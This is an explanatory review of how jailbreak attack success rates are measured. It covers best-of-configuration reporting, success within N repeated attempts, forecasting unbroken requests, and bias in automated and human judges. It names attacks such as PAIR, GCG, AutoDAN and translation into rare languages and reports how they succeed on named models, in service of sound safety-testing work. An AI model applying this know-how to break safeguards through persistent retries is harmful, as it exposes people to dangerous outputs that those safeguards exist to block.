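Many attacks have settings, such as which template to use or how many rounds of revision to allow. A paper that tries several combinations and reports the highest ASR is also picking a winner. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose a measure of how far the reported figure is from the average:

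variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

A variant sensitivity of 0 means that every configuration does equally well, and a value near 1 means that only a few work. One test ran PAIR on 100 HarmBench requests against Mistral-7B, using three templates with one, two or three rounds each. The best of the nine configurations had an ASR of 69% and the mean was 39.7%, so the variant sensitivity was 0.425.

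Much of that difference comes from including runs with fewer rounds, which give the attack fewer chances. With three rounds alone, the templates scored 53%, 55% and 69%, and the sensitivity is only 0.14. The measure therefore depends heavily on which configurations the tester includes. Some of the remaining gap may be luck, because even if all three templates had a true rate of 59%, the highest score on 100 requests would be about 63% on average.

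Luck raises the best score more when more configurations are compared. Maple and colleagues also tested 36 configurations of an attack that teaches the model a code, sampling one response per request for each configuration. If all 36 had p = 0.5 on the same number of requests, the best would score about 61% by luck alone. The actual differences were far larger than luck would produce. On Mistral-7B, the best configuration reached 81% and the mean was 16%, with many configurations at or near zero.

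High variant sensitivity can change which of two attacks looks better. Maple and colleagues give the example of one attack with a best ASR of 80% and a sensitivity of 0.8, and another with a best ASR of 50% and a sensitivity of 0.2. Their mean ASRs are 16% and 40%, so the attack with the higher best ASR is much worse on average.

They discuss the obvious objection that papers should report the best configuration because an attacker would use it. They agree that this result is meaningful and want papers to publish the other figures next to it. The objection is a strong one against ranking attacks by their mean over configurations, since that mean includes settings that nobody would use. Averaging over responses still describes what an attacker will get, because an attacker can choose the template but not the model's random draw.

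However, the objection only justifies reporting the configuration that is actually best, which may differ from the one that scored highest by chance. To reduce the effect of chance, a tester can choose the configuration on one half of the requests and report its result on the other half. Using only half the requests for the result makes the standard error about 40% larger, though extra responses can offset part of this increase.

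Testing on requests not used for tuning matters most when a paper compares its own tuned attack with an older one run at a single setting. If both attacks have p = 0.5 at every setting, and the paper reports the best of 36 configurations for its own, the new attack will appear to lead by about 11 points on 100 requests. With ten responses per request, the false lead shrinks to about 3 points. On requests not used for tuning, it is zero on average.

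## What if an attacker can try many times?

The averaged success rate measures how often an attack works. But an attacker who needs only one harmful answer can keep trying until one arrives, so in that case the attack should be judged by its chance of succeeding at least once in N attempts. Averaging over more responses doesn't measure this chance, and the two measures can rank the same attacks in opposite orders.

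### From one attempt to many

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then N independent attempts all fail with probability (1−p)ᴺ, so

success within N attempts = 1 − (1−p)ᴺ

For a single request, that gives:

| p | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
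| 0.3 | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Even a prompt that fails 99 times in 100 gives an attacker a slightly better than even chance after 69 attempts. (The upper bound for a run of refusals comes from the same formula, solved for p.)

Suppose attack A has p = 0.3 on every request, while attack B has p = 0.8 on half the requests and p = 0 on the rest.

| Attempts per request | Attack A | Attack B |
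|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 51% | 48% |
| 5 | 83% | 50% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

B is better on average, but A overtakes it at the second attempt, and B can never exceed 50%. Making ten attempts instead of one raises the success rate by 67 percentage points on a request with p = 0.3, by only 20 points on a request with p = 0.8, and not at all on a request with p = 0. For a given average p, success within N attempts is therefore highest when p is the same on every request. It is lowest when the attack always works on some requests and never on the others, because repetition then adds nothing.

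The average is still the right figure for some threats. Suppose ten people each try the attack once on a different, randomly chosen request, and the provider wants to know whether any of them will succeed. Each attempt succeeds with a probability equal to the mean of p, so the chance of at least one success is 97.2% for A and 99.4% for B. B's chance is higher however many people try. Feng and colleagues derive both this case and the case of repeated attempts at the same request. The expected number of harmful answers also depends only on the average. For example, a million attempts with a mean p of 0.0001 produce about 100 harmful answers, however p varies between requests.

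The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both the share of individual attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did, for an automated attack called Shade. In areas such as cyberattacks and influence operations, attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios. For biological and chemical weapons, attempts also rarely succeeded, and fewer than half of the scenarios could be broken. Shade explores many dead ends by design, so its success rate per attempt partly reflects how it searches and isn't an estimate of p for any one prompt.

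### A rate from 392 responses against a rate from one

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison that mixed the two kinds of figure. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, Generation Exploitation, had an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for GCG. Their attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings. They sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising response, and the judge decided whether it succeeded.

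The GCG search ran for 500 steps, and only one response to the final prompt was judged. The 89% is therefore close to a rate of success within 392 attempts, while GCG's 31% is a rate for one attempt, so comparing them doesn't show which attack is more effective. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so even a very weak attack could reach a high rate when any success counts.

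Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 89% success rate within 392 attempts rose only modestly when the judge assessed every response. They checked this because the scoring model might have missed successes that the judge would have accepted.

They then tested whether the decoding settings made any difference beyond the extra attempts. They sampled 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests at each of the 49 settings, or 240,100 responses per model, so that they could compare 49 attempts at one setting with a single attempt at the same setting. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, since the original study had stopped at 1.0.

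On Llama 2 13B Chat, the average success rate stayed near 20% at every setting except the highest temperatures. The rate of success within 49 attempts, however, rose with temperature and with a wider choice of tokens at each step. Most of the apparent benefit of the random settings therefore came from combining them with many attempts. The result was less clear on the 7B version, where the average success rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

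### How can the average stay flat while success within 49 attempts rises?

At the least random sampling settings, most requests either almost always succeed or almost always fail, so repeating them changes little. A higher temperature lowers the chance of success on many requests but raises it from practically zero to slightly above zero on others. These changes cancel out in the average success rate per attempt. Over 49 attempts, however, the small gains raise the chance of at least one success far more than the losses lower it.

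In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 requests have p = 1 at a low temperature and the other 80 have p = 0. The average success rate per attempt and the success rate within 49 attempts are both 20%. At a higher temperature, 25 requests have p = 0.68 and 75 have p = 0.04. The average per attempt is still 20%, but the success rate within 49 attempts is 90%.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe this change as a rise in the entropy of the distribution of p, meaning that its values spread over more of the range. The between-request variance can fall even as the entropy rises. In the invented case, it falls from 0.16 to 0.077 because the values of p move away from 0 and 1. The average of p(1−p) rises by the same amount, so variance shifts from the choice of requests to the sampling of responses. Greedy decoding does the reverse in Miller's example.

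### How well do plain requests do with the same number of attempts?

Many papers compare an attack with a baseline of sending each request unchanged. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a comparison by Chu and colleagues of 17 attacks on eight models. Chu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of about 50 attempts worked, but gave the unchanged requests only one attempt each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unchanged requests had a success rate of 31%.

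When Chouldechova and colleagues tried each of the same 160 plain requests 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate rose to 83%. The best attack in the original comparison had reached 88% on that model, and most others had stayed below 60%. Much of the apparent advantage of sophisticated attacks may therefore have come from having 50 attempts.

The 83% should not be read as a direct match for the 88%. The two studies used different judges, and a judge's false positives build up over 50 attempts. A temperature of 2.0 is also well above ordinary settings. The requests were often mild, including one for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can reasonably answer. Even so, the baseline should get as many attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that any new attack scored on its best result from K attempts be required to beat the best of K responses to the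 plain request.

### Have testers measured such reversals?

Feng and colleagues found one between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM, which writes suffixes, did better with one attempt per request than the method that randomly alters letters. By 15 attempts the order had switched. Their fitted curves give these success rates, with the measured result for 1,000 attempts in the last column:

| Attack | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 1,000 attempts (measured) |
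|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 27% | 52% | 75% |
| Altered letters | 15% | 56% | 93% |

The fits also suggest why. About 26% of requests have p below 0.001 under ADV-LLM, compared with about 11% under altered letters. Like attack B in the invented example, ADV-LLM works very well on some requests and hardly ever on others. Altering letters is less effective on a typical easy request but leaves fewer requests nearly impossible.

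Beyer and colleagues also found that sampling more responses can reverse which of two models looks safer. With one response per request, the GCG attack had a success rate of 20% against Gemma 3 1B and 37% against Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses, the rates were 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama. Beyer and colleagues attribute the reversal to Gemma's tendency to produce rare but severe harmful answers.

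The second half of that reversal is less certain than the first. On 100 requests, in an unpaired comparison, the 17-point gap with one response is about 2.7 standard errors, but the 8-point gap with 50 responses is only about 1.5. A paired analysis might settle whether the smaller gap is real. Either way, Llama was clearly easier to jailbreak with one response, and that difference disappeared with 50.

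In the same study, sampling more responses reversed the ranking of two versions of GCG with different search objectives on Llama 3.1 8B. The usual version led by 37% to 29% with one response but trailed by 79% to 84% with 50. On Gemma 3 1B, it led with both one response and 50.

A very large N doesn't solve the problem, because success rates then cluster near 100%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the three attacks that Feng and colleagues tested all reached 97% to 100% within 1,000 attempts, although their average success rates were 68%, 10% and 5%. An attacker limited to five attempts would notice a large difference between them. If a provider blocks accounts after a few suspicious requests, the result for 1,000 attempts may matter little, unless the attacker can keep opening new accounts.

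Since the ranking can depend on N, a tester who picks N after seeing the results can also pick the winner. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, therefore advises choosing several values of N beforehand and reporting the result for each.

### What counts as one attempt?

The formula 1 − (1−p)ᴺ assumes that attempts are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability p. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that near-copies of one prompt, independent random variations and attacks that adapt to earlier failures produce different curves of success against number of attempts. Two studies that both report success within 50 attempts may therefore not be measuring the same thing.

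Suppose an attack can generate many prompts for one request, and half of them succeed 60% of the time while the other half never succeed. The average success rate per attempt is 30% whether the attacker generates a new prompt for each attempt or reuses one prompt. But over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 97% with new prompts and only 50% with a single prompt, because half the prompts never work.

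*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested many random variations of each request and sampled many responses to each variation, changing the two numbers separately. A few extra responses to the same variation helped an attacker about as much as the same number of new variations, but after a point they helped less. A result for 100 variations with one response each is therefore not interchangeable with a result for one variation with 100 responses.

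Attacks that revise their prompts are harder to compare because later attempts depend on earlier ones. Beyer and colleagues suspected that attacks like PAIR succeed more because of the extra attempts than because of better prompts, and they cite Yang and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem*, for similar findings. Giving a simple attack the same number of attempts would help test this.

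Nguyen and colleagues note that matching the number of attempts still doesn't match the effort. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison with GCG, in which GCG would also get credit if any of 392 prompts from its search succeeded. But Beyer and colleagues estimate that one step of a GCG search takes as much compute as generating 92 responses of 256 tokens. A search of 500 steps would then take as much compute as about 46,000 responses, over a hundred times the 392 that the other attack used. Comparing the attacks at equal compute could therefore give quite different results from comparing them at equal numbers of responses. Which comparison is more useful depends on whether the attacker is limited mainly by the cost of computing or by the number of requests the provider will tolerate.

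### Estimating success within N from saved responses

A tester who has collected K responses per request for the average can also use them to estimate success within N attempts, as long as N is no larger than K. If c of the K responses succeeded, the estimate for that request is

1 − C(K−c, N) / C(K, N)

where C(K, N) is the number of ways to choose N responses out of K. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. Chen and colleagues proposed this estimator in 2021 for tests of code writing, where the question is whether any of N programs works.

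Suppose one response in ten succeeded and N is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten responses, and 126 of them leave out the success, so the estimate is 50%. The tester repeats this for every request and averages the results. For large K the numbers of combinations become enormous, but the fraction also equals a product that is easy to compute:

C(K−c, N) / C(K, N) = (1 − N/K) × (1 − N/(K−1)) × … × (1 − N/(K−c+1))

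The estimator is unbiased because any N of the K independent responses are N independent attempts. Averaging over every possible choice of N responses uses all the data without changing the expected value.

Estimating p as c/K and inserting it into 1 − (1−p)ᴺ gives results that are too low on average. Take p = 0.1, K = 10 and N = 5, where the true chance is 41%. If exactly one response succeeds, the estimate is correct. If none succeeds, which happens 35% of the time, the estimate is 0%, or 41 points too low. If two succeed, it is 67%, or 26 points too high. An overestimate of p raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it, and the average estimate is 35%. The error is larger with N = 10, where the average is 49% and the true chance is 65%.

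Putting the average success rate for the whole test into the formula causes the opposite error. Attack B averages 40%, so the formula would predict success on 99% of requests within ten attempts, when the true figure is 50%. The formula holds for one request at a time, so the tester has to apply the estimator to each request before averaging.

Collecting more than N responses per request makes the estimate more precise. If the number collected, K, equals N, each request can score only 0 or 1. For p = 0.1 and N = 5, raising K from 5 to 10 lowers the standard deviation for one request from 49 percentage points to 33. To get a standard error for requests of this kind, the tester can treat the estimates for the n requests as the data, just as with averaged scores.

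Stopping at the first success is less of a problem here than for estimating p. If a tester tries each request up to 50 times and records the first successful attempt, the share of requests that succeeded by attempt N is an unbiased estimate of the success rate within N attempts, for any N up to 50.

No unbiased estimate of 1 − (1−p)ᴺ exists when N is larger than K. This expression is a polynomial in p of degree N, but the expected value of anything computed from K yes-or-no responses is a polynomial in p of degree at most K. A tester who has 100 responses and wants to estimate the chance of success within 1,000 attempts therefore has to assume something about the requests that have not succeeded yet.

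### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

For any single request with p above zero, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as N grows. The share of requests in a test set that remain unbroken usually falls much more slowly, because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones are left, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. After 1,000 attempts, nearly all the unbroken requests have a p of around 0.001 or less.

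"How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?" proves that the shape of the curve after many attempts (large N) depends on how many requests have a per-attempt success probability p close to zero. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of requests still unbroken eventually falls as a power law, in proportion to N^(−b). The paper reports this pattern in jailbreak results for several commercial models on 159 HarmBench requests. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request succeeded within the available attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the curve.

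The density of a beta distribution with parameters a and b is proportional to p^(a−1) near p = 0, so it also leads to a power law. Feng and colleagues use this in three steps to forecast success within many attempts.

First, they make K attempts at every request and count the successes. Second, they find the values of a and b that make the observed counts most probable. This is better than fitting a curve to the observed shares, because it allows for the fact that a request with no successes in 100 attempts may still have a p above zero. Third, they extend the curve from the last measured point:

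unbroken share after N attempts ≈ unbroken share after K attempts × (K/N)ᵃ

Suppose 25% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and a is 0.37. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 0.25 × 0.1^0.37, or about 11% unbroken, which means success on 89% of requests. With a = 0.16, the unbroken share would fall only to 17%. A larger a therefore means faster growth in the success rate. (Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage about the number of attempts needed, but their own formulas contradict it.)

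To test the method, they sampled 10,000 attempts per request for each combination of three attacks, two models and two judges. They used 100 of the attempts per request to forecast the rate of success within 1,000 attempts, and compared the forecast with the rate in the full data. The mean error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points when each request's observed success share was inserted as p in 1 − (1−p)ᴺ.

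The introduction to their paper gives the first error as 1.25 points, but the 12 results average 1.66, which is the figure in the abstract. Elsewhere they give 1.8 and 9.4 points for what appears to be the same comparison. The forecast was several times more accurate than the simple method by any of these figures.

The simple method is a weak baseline, though. It treats every request without a success in 100 attempts as impossible, so it was bound to do badly at 1,000. The forecast was also too low in nine of the 12 cases and too high in only two, which is a problem for safety testing because low forecasts understate the risk. In the worst case, it predicted 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%.

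The method can also work with much less data when N is modest. For Jailbreak-R1 on GPT-4.1-mini, ten attempts per request gave a forecast of 93.1% success within 50 attempts, and the measured rate was 93.3%. The formula can also be solved for the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate, but this number is harder to predict. Using 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues forecast that three attacks would need 466, 382 and 197 attempts to succeed on 95% of requests. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

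### When does the forecast fail?

Some requests may never succeed, no matter how many times the attacker tries. A single beta curve can't represent this because it always approaches 100%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that adds a fixed share of impossible requests, so that the curve levels off below 100%. But a tester can't tell an impossible request from a very hard one by counting failures. The beta distribution fitted the observed counts acceptably in only nine of the study's 12 combinations, although the forecasts for the other three were still fairly close.

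Biroli tested the beta forecast over a longer range, using two Qwen models and 400 requests. He fitted it to at most 100 attempts and extended it to 10,000. Most attempts added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request instead of changing its text. The beta forecast of the share of requests still unbroken was typically off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and almost 2 on the other. Biroli's own forecast, which assumes a different distribution of p near zero, was off by a factor of about 1.2 on both.

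Those factors change the success rate itself little when almost every request has been broken. On the smaller model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Beyond that, the unbroken share was below 0.1%, or less than one request in 400, so an error by a factor of 1.7 changes the success rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. The error matters more under a stricter judge, where up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded.

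Researchers also disagree about the shape of the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that under strong attacks the share of requests still unbroken eventually falls exponentially with the number of attempts, faster than any power law. Biroli argues that this can happen simply because the test set is finite. Once only the hardest request is likely to remain unbroken, the curve follows the exponential fall in that request's own chance of remaining unbroken. Biroli reran the analysis on random subsets of the requests and found that the exponential fall began after more attempts in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

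For an attack that generates independent variations, these results support forecasting up to about ten times as many attempts as the tester has made. They don't support this for an attack that learns from its failures, because p then changes from one attempt to the next.

### Rare successes among many users

A developer may care less about one persistent attacker than about millions of users who each send something different. A small test can easily miss the dangerous queries. If one query in a million has p = 0.5, a test of 1,000 random queries has a 99.9% chance of including none of them, but ten million user queries would include about ten.

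*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a method for estimating such risks before release. The method measures the probability of the unwanted behavior for each query in a test set and uses the highest values to forecast how risk grows with the number of queries. The forecasts use extreme-value distributions, which describe the largest of many random values. In effect, they extend the upper end of the distribution of p, while Feng and colleagues' forecast for repeated attempts depends mostly on the lower end.

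The paper notes that its forecasts don't include estimates of their own uncertainty and that they depend on whether the test set captures the extreme cases. They also assume that future queries will resemble the test queries. The paper suggests using past queries from real users, or a small trial release, to make that more likely. It also proposes tracking the highest probability observed during deployment and updating the forecast as data come in.

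The assumption that future queries will resemble the tested ones is reasonable for ordinary users who run into a harmful answer by accident. It is much weaker for jailbreaks, because an attacker looks for prompts unlike those the developer tested. A new attack can raise the probability of a harmful answer on many requests at once, and no amount of sampling from older queries would have predicted the increase.

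## Does averaging also remove the judge's mistakes?

Averaging reduces the effect of a judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. If a judge always gives the wrong verdict on a certain kind of response, collecting more responses makes the measured success rate more precise but no closer to the truth. Consistent errors can also make one attack look more effective than another, and they build up quickly when an attack counts as successful if one of many attempts succeeds.

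### Random and consistent errors

A judge makes a random error when its verdict on the same response changes from one try to the next. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured such changes in a judge that compared pairs of answers to ordinary questions and picked the better one. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature zero, and it saw each of 50 pairs ten times. Its verdict never changed on 80% of the pairs. On the rest, two verdicts on the same pair disagreed about a third of the time, which comes to 6.4% over all pairs. (Monteuuis and colleagues' judges showed no sign of such changes at temperature zero.)

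When a response only translates the request back into English, keyword matching always wrongly counts it as a success, so averaging ten verdicts would not remove the error.

Consistent differences between judges seem to be larger than the random variation within one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge at temperature 1 agreed with itself 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran a judge ten times on the same outputs and found a typical standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 in its scores. The standard deviation between three different judges was 0.10 to 0.22. The variance between judges was therefore roughly 5 to 17 times as large, so averaging repeated runs of one judge would leave most of the disagreement in place. Neither study tested jailbreaks.

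### What a biased judge measures on average

Two rates describe the accuracy of a yes-or-no judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed responses that it counts as successes. The tester must first define success, because both rates depend on that definition. The true success rate is the share of all responses that meet it.

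Suppose the true rate is 10%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 10%. Out of 1,000 responses, 100 are real successes, and the judge counts 90 of them. It also counts 90 of the 900 failures. The measured rate is 18%, nearly twice the true one. In general,

expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The success probability p is a measured rate in this sense, because its definition uses the judge's verdicts. A tester who estimates p perfectly still gets 18% in this example:

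| Responses | Typical 95% interval | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.5% to 25.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 15.6% to 20.4% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 17.2% to 18.8% | 10% |

The interval contains the true rate in a little under half of such tests with 100 responses, and almost never with 1,000. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) likewise found that the uncorrected interval nearly always missed the true rate, except at a few values of that rate, in simulations with 1,000 responses, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3.

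Those exceptions occur where the two kinds of error cancel out, at a true rate of FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which was 75% in the simulations. The measured rate is too high below this point and too low above it. Since many attacks succeed on only a small share of responses, false positives usually matter more than missed successes.

### Can one judge favour an attack?

If a judge has the same error rates for two attacks, its bias partly cancels in a comparison. Subtracting one expected rate from the other gives

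measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

If the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, a true lead of 20 points becomes a measured lead of 16. The better attack still scores higher on average, but the smaller gap takes more responses to detect.

The comparison can be wrong when the judge's error rates differ between the systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. The whole 14-point gap comes from the judge, and a larger test would make it look more convincing. The same can happen with two attacks on one system if, for example, one makes the model produce garbled text that the judge mistakes for an answer.

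Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a published case in which changing the judge reversed the order of two models under one attack. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language-model judge gave 64% and 36%, respectively.

The finding that o1 correctly refused significantly more harmful requests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet also depended on the judge. Beyer and colleagues point to a human check of the same test in the original paper's appendix, which found that o1 refused correctly 92% of the time and Sonnet 90%. The automatic judge had underestimated Sonnet by about 11 points and o1 by only 4.5. Using the human judgments, the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally safe, rises from 0.004 to 0.38.

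Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on 5.3 million responses from ten attacks on 25 models. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25 percentage points on individual attacks and up to 24 on individual models. Beyer and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new attack or defence should check about 100 responses by hand. That is enough to reveal a badly biased judge, but the estimated error rate can still be off by several percentage points.

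### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues scored their eight attacks with keyword matching and two other judges. One was a trained classifier that gave each response a risk score, and scores above 0.5 counted as successes. The other was the language model Qwen3-30B, which followed the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a published scoring method. It checked whether the response refused and rated how specific and convincing it was. With 50 requests on each of three models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), there were 150 cases per attack:

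| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of compliance in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
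| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under the Qwen3 judge. With 150 cases, sampling error is about four points at most, so chance can't explain the fall from 96.0% to 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses that a scoring model picked for Vicuna, and 31 only translated the request back into English.

The classifier was stricter than the Qwen3 judge on some attacks and more lenient on others. It counted no successes for DeepInception, where the Qwen3 judge counted 56, but 94 for translation, where the Qwen3 judge counted 4. This may be because the judges use different definitions of success. Nguyen and colleagues stress that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, and they had no independent human labels to settle it. They also had not validated the Qwen3 judge. The same model wrote the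 prompts for the persuasion attack, which ranked first under the Qwen3 judge, with 100% success on Vicuna.

A second experiment changed the number of attempts instead of the judge. On Vicuna, according to the Qwen3 judge, DeepInception's success rate rose from 32% with one response per request to 66% with five. Rewriting's success rate fell from 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each to 16% with one such search. Because rewriting had both fewer responses and fewer starting points, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

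Nguyen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance for any of these differences, and they did not repeat the complete experiment. By a simple unpaired calculation, the gap between the two attacks was about 3.4 standard errors before the change and 5.9 after it, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the reversal. But that calculation assumes the judge's verdicts are correct, and a judge that handles fiction and rewritten prompts differently could have changed both gaps.

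### What did human readers find?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with human labels on responses to actual attacks. The researchers gave 100 HarmBench requests to four open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, both as plain requests and using four attacks (GCG, REINFORCE-GCG, Best-of-N and PAIR). They labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people to label another 4,272. Labels ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or above counted as harmful. In a check of 90 of the hired labels, 95% agreed on whether the response was harmful.

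The four judges were Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier. On a subset of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, the judges did little better on average than the 50% accuracy expected from random guessing. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's. Moving the threshold for a "harmful" verdict did not help much. JailJudge's scores for Llama's responses separated harmful from harmless with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

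The judges would do better than this in an ordinary test, because the researchers labelled only the responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which are the most common responses and the easiest to judge. The audit therefore shows that other judges are poor at correcting StrongREJECT's mistakes, but its accuracy figures can't serve as the TPR and FPR for all of an attack's responses.

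The audit also gives evidence about StrongREJECT's accuracy. By the paper's counts, human labellers rated 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. Either these counts or the percentages printed beside them are swapped, but the counts fit the paper's report that higher harm ratings were rarer. If the counts are right, only about 22% of these flagged responses were real successes. The sample was not drawn at random from all flagged responses, so this share would differ in another test.

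Using several judges didn't solve the problem either, because averaging over judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong by the human labels. When three judges were all wrong about a response, the fourth's accuracy was as low as 17%.

### Correcting the measured rate

A tester who knows the error rates can turn the formula round:

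true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For Chouldechova and colleagues' two systems, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, both equal to 50%. The method is called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests.

In practice, the tester has to estimate both error rates from responses that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance. With m for the measured rate, t for the corrected rate, K for the number of judged responses, and h₀ and h₁ for the numbers of human-labelled failures and successes, it is

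[ m(1−m)/K + (1−t)² × FPR(1−FPR)/h₀ + t² × TPR(1−TPR)/h₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

Judging more responses shrinks only the first term. In the earlier example with a true rate of 10%, if people label 200 randomly chosen responses, they will find about 180 failures and 20 successes. With these labels, the corrected rate has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points even if the number of judged responses is unlimited. The tester could instead ignore the judge and report the share of successes among the 200 labelled responses, which has a standard error of only 2.1 points.

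At a true rate of 10%, the judge would have to be right on about 93% of both successes and failures for the correction to beat the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, and none met this requirement. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on an easier test. Correction is therefore most useful with a good judge or when human labels from earlier work still apply.

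The correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because its denominator is then near zero. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. If TPR and FPR are equal, the verdicts contain no information about the true rate, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case when it derives the estimator's properties.

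Borrowing error rates from another model or attack can be worse than not correcting at all. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5. However, the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a TPR only 0.09 above the FPR, against 0.38 for Qwen. The estimates of Gemma's lead were:

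| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

PPI++ starts from the human-labelled average for each model and gives the judge's verdicts less weight the worse the judge is. It was the only method that got the direction of the difference right, but its estimate of the lead was still three times too high. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's TPR and FPR for each model with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when those rates look poor. For jailbreaks, the error rates should also be measured on responses produced by the attack being tested, since the judge may rarely have seen similar text.

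### When one false positive is enough

False positives inflate success within N attempts far more than they inflate the averaged rate. Suppose a model gives 100 harmless responses to a request and the judge has an FPR of 2%. The averaged rate is 2% instead of zero, an error most testers could tolerate. But the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If every request in the test is like this one, the tester reports success within 100 attempts on about 87% of requests when the true figure is zero.

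This calculation assumes that false positives occur independently. If the judge instead misjudges every response to 2% of the requests and no responses to the rest, the result after 100 attempts is still 2%. Real judges probably fall between these cases.

False positives may have built up in this way in Nguyen and colleagues' test of Llama 2 7B with 100 responses to each plain request. With one response per request, none of the three judges had flagged a success on this model. With 100, keyword matching flagged at least one on every request, the classifier on 80% and the Qwen3 judge on 50%. Some of the flagged responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. The informal manual review found a success on 42% of requests. If that figure is right and a request counts as a success when any of its responses is flagged, a false positive rate of 1% would be enough to raise the result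 to about 79%. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how many of the extra successes are real.

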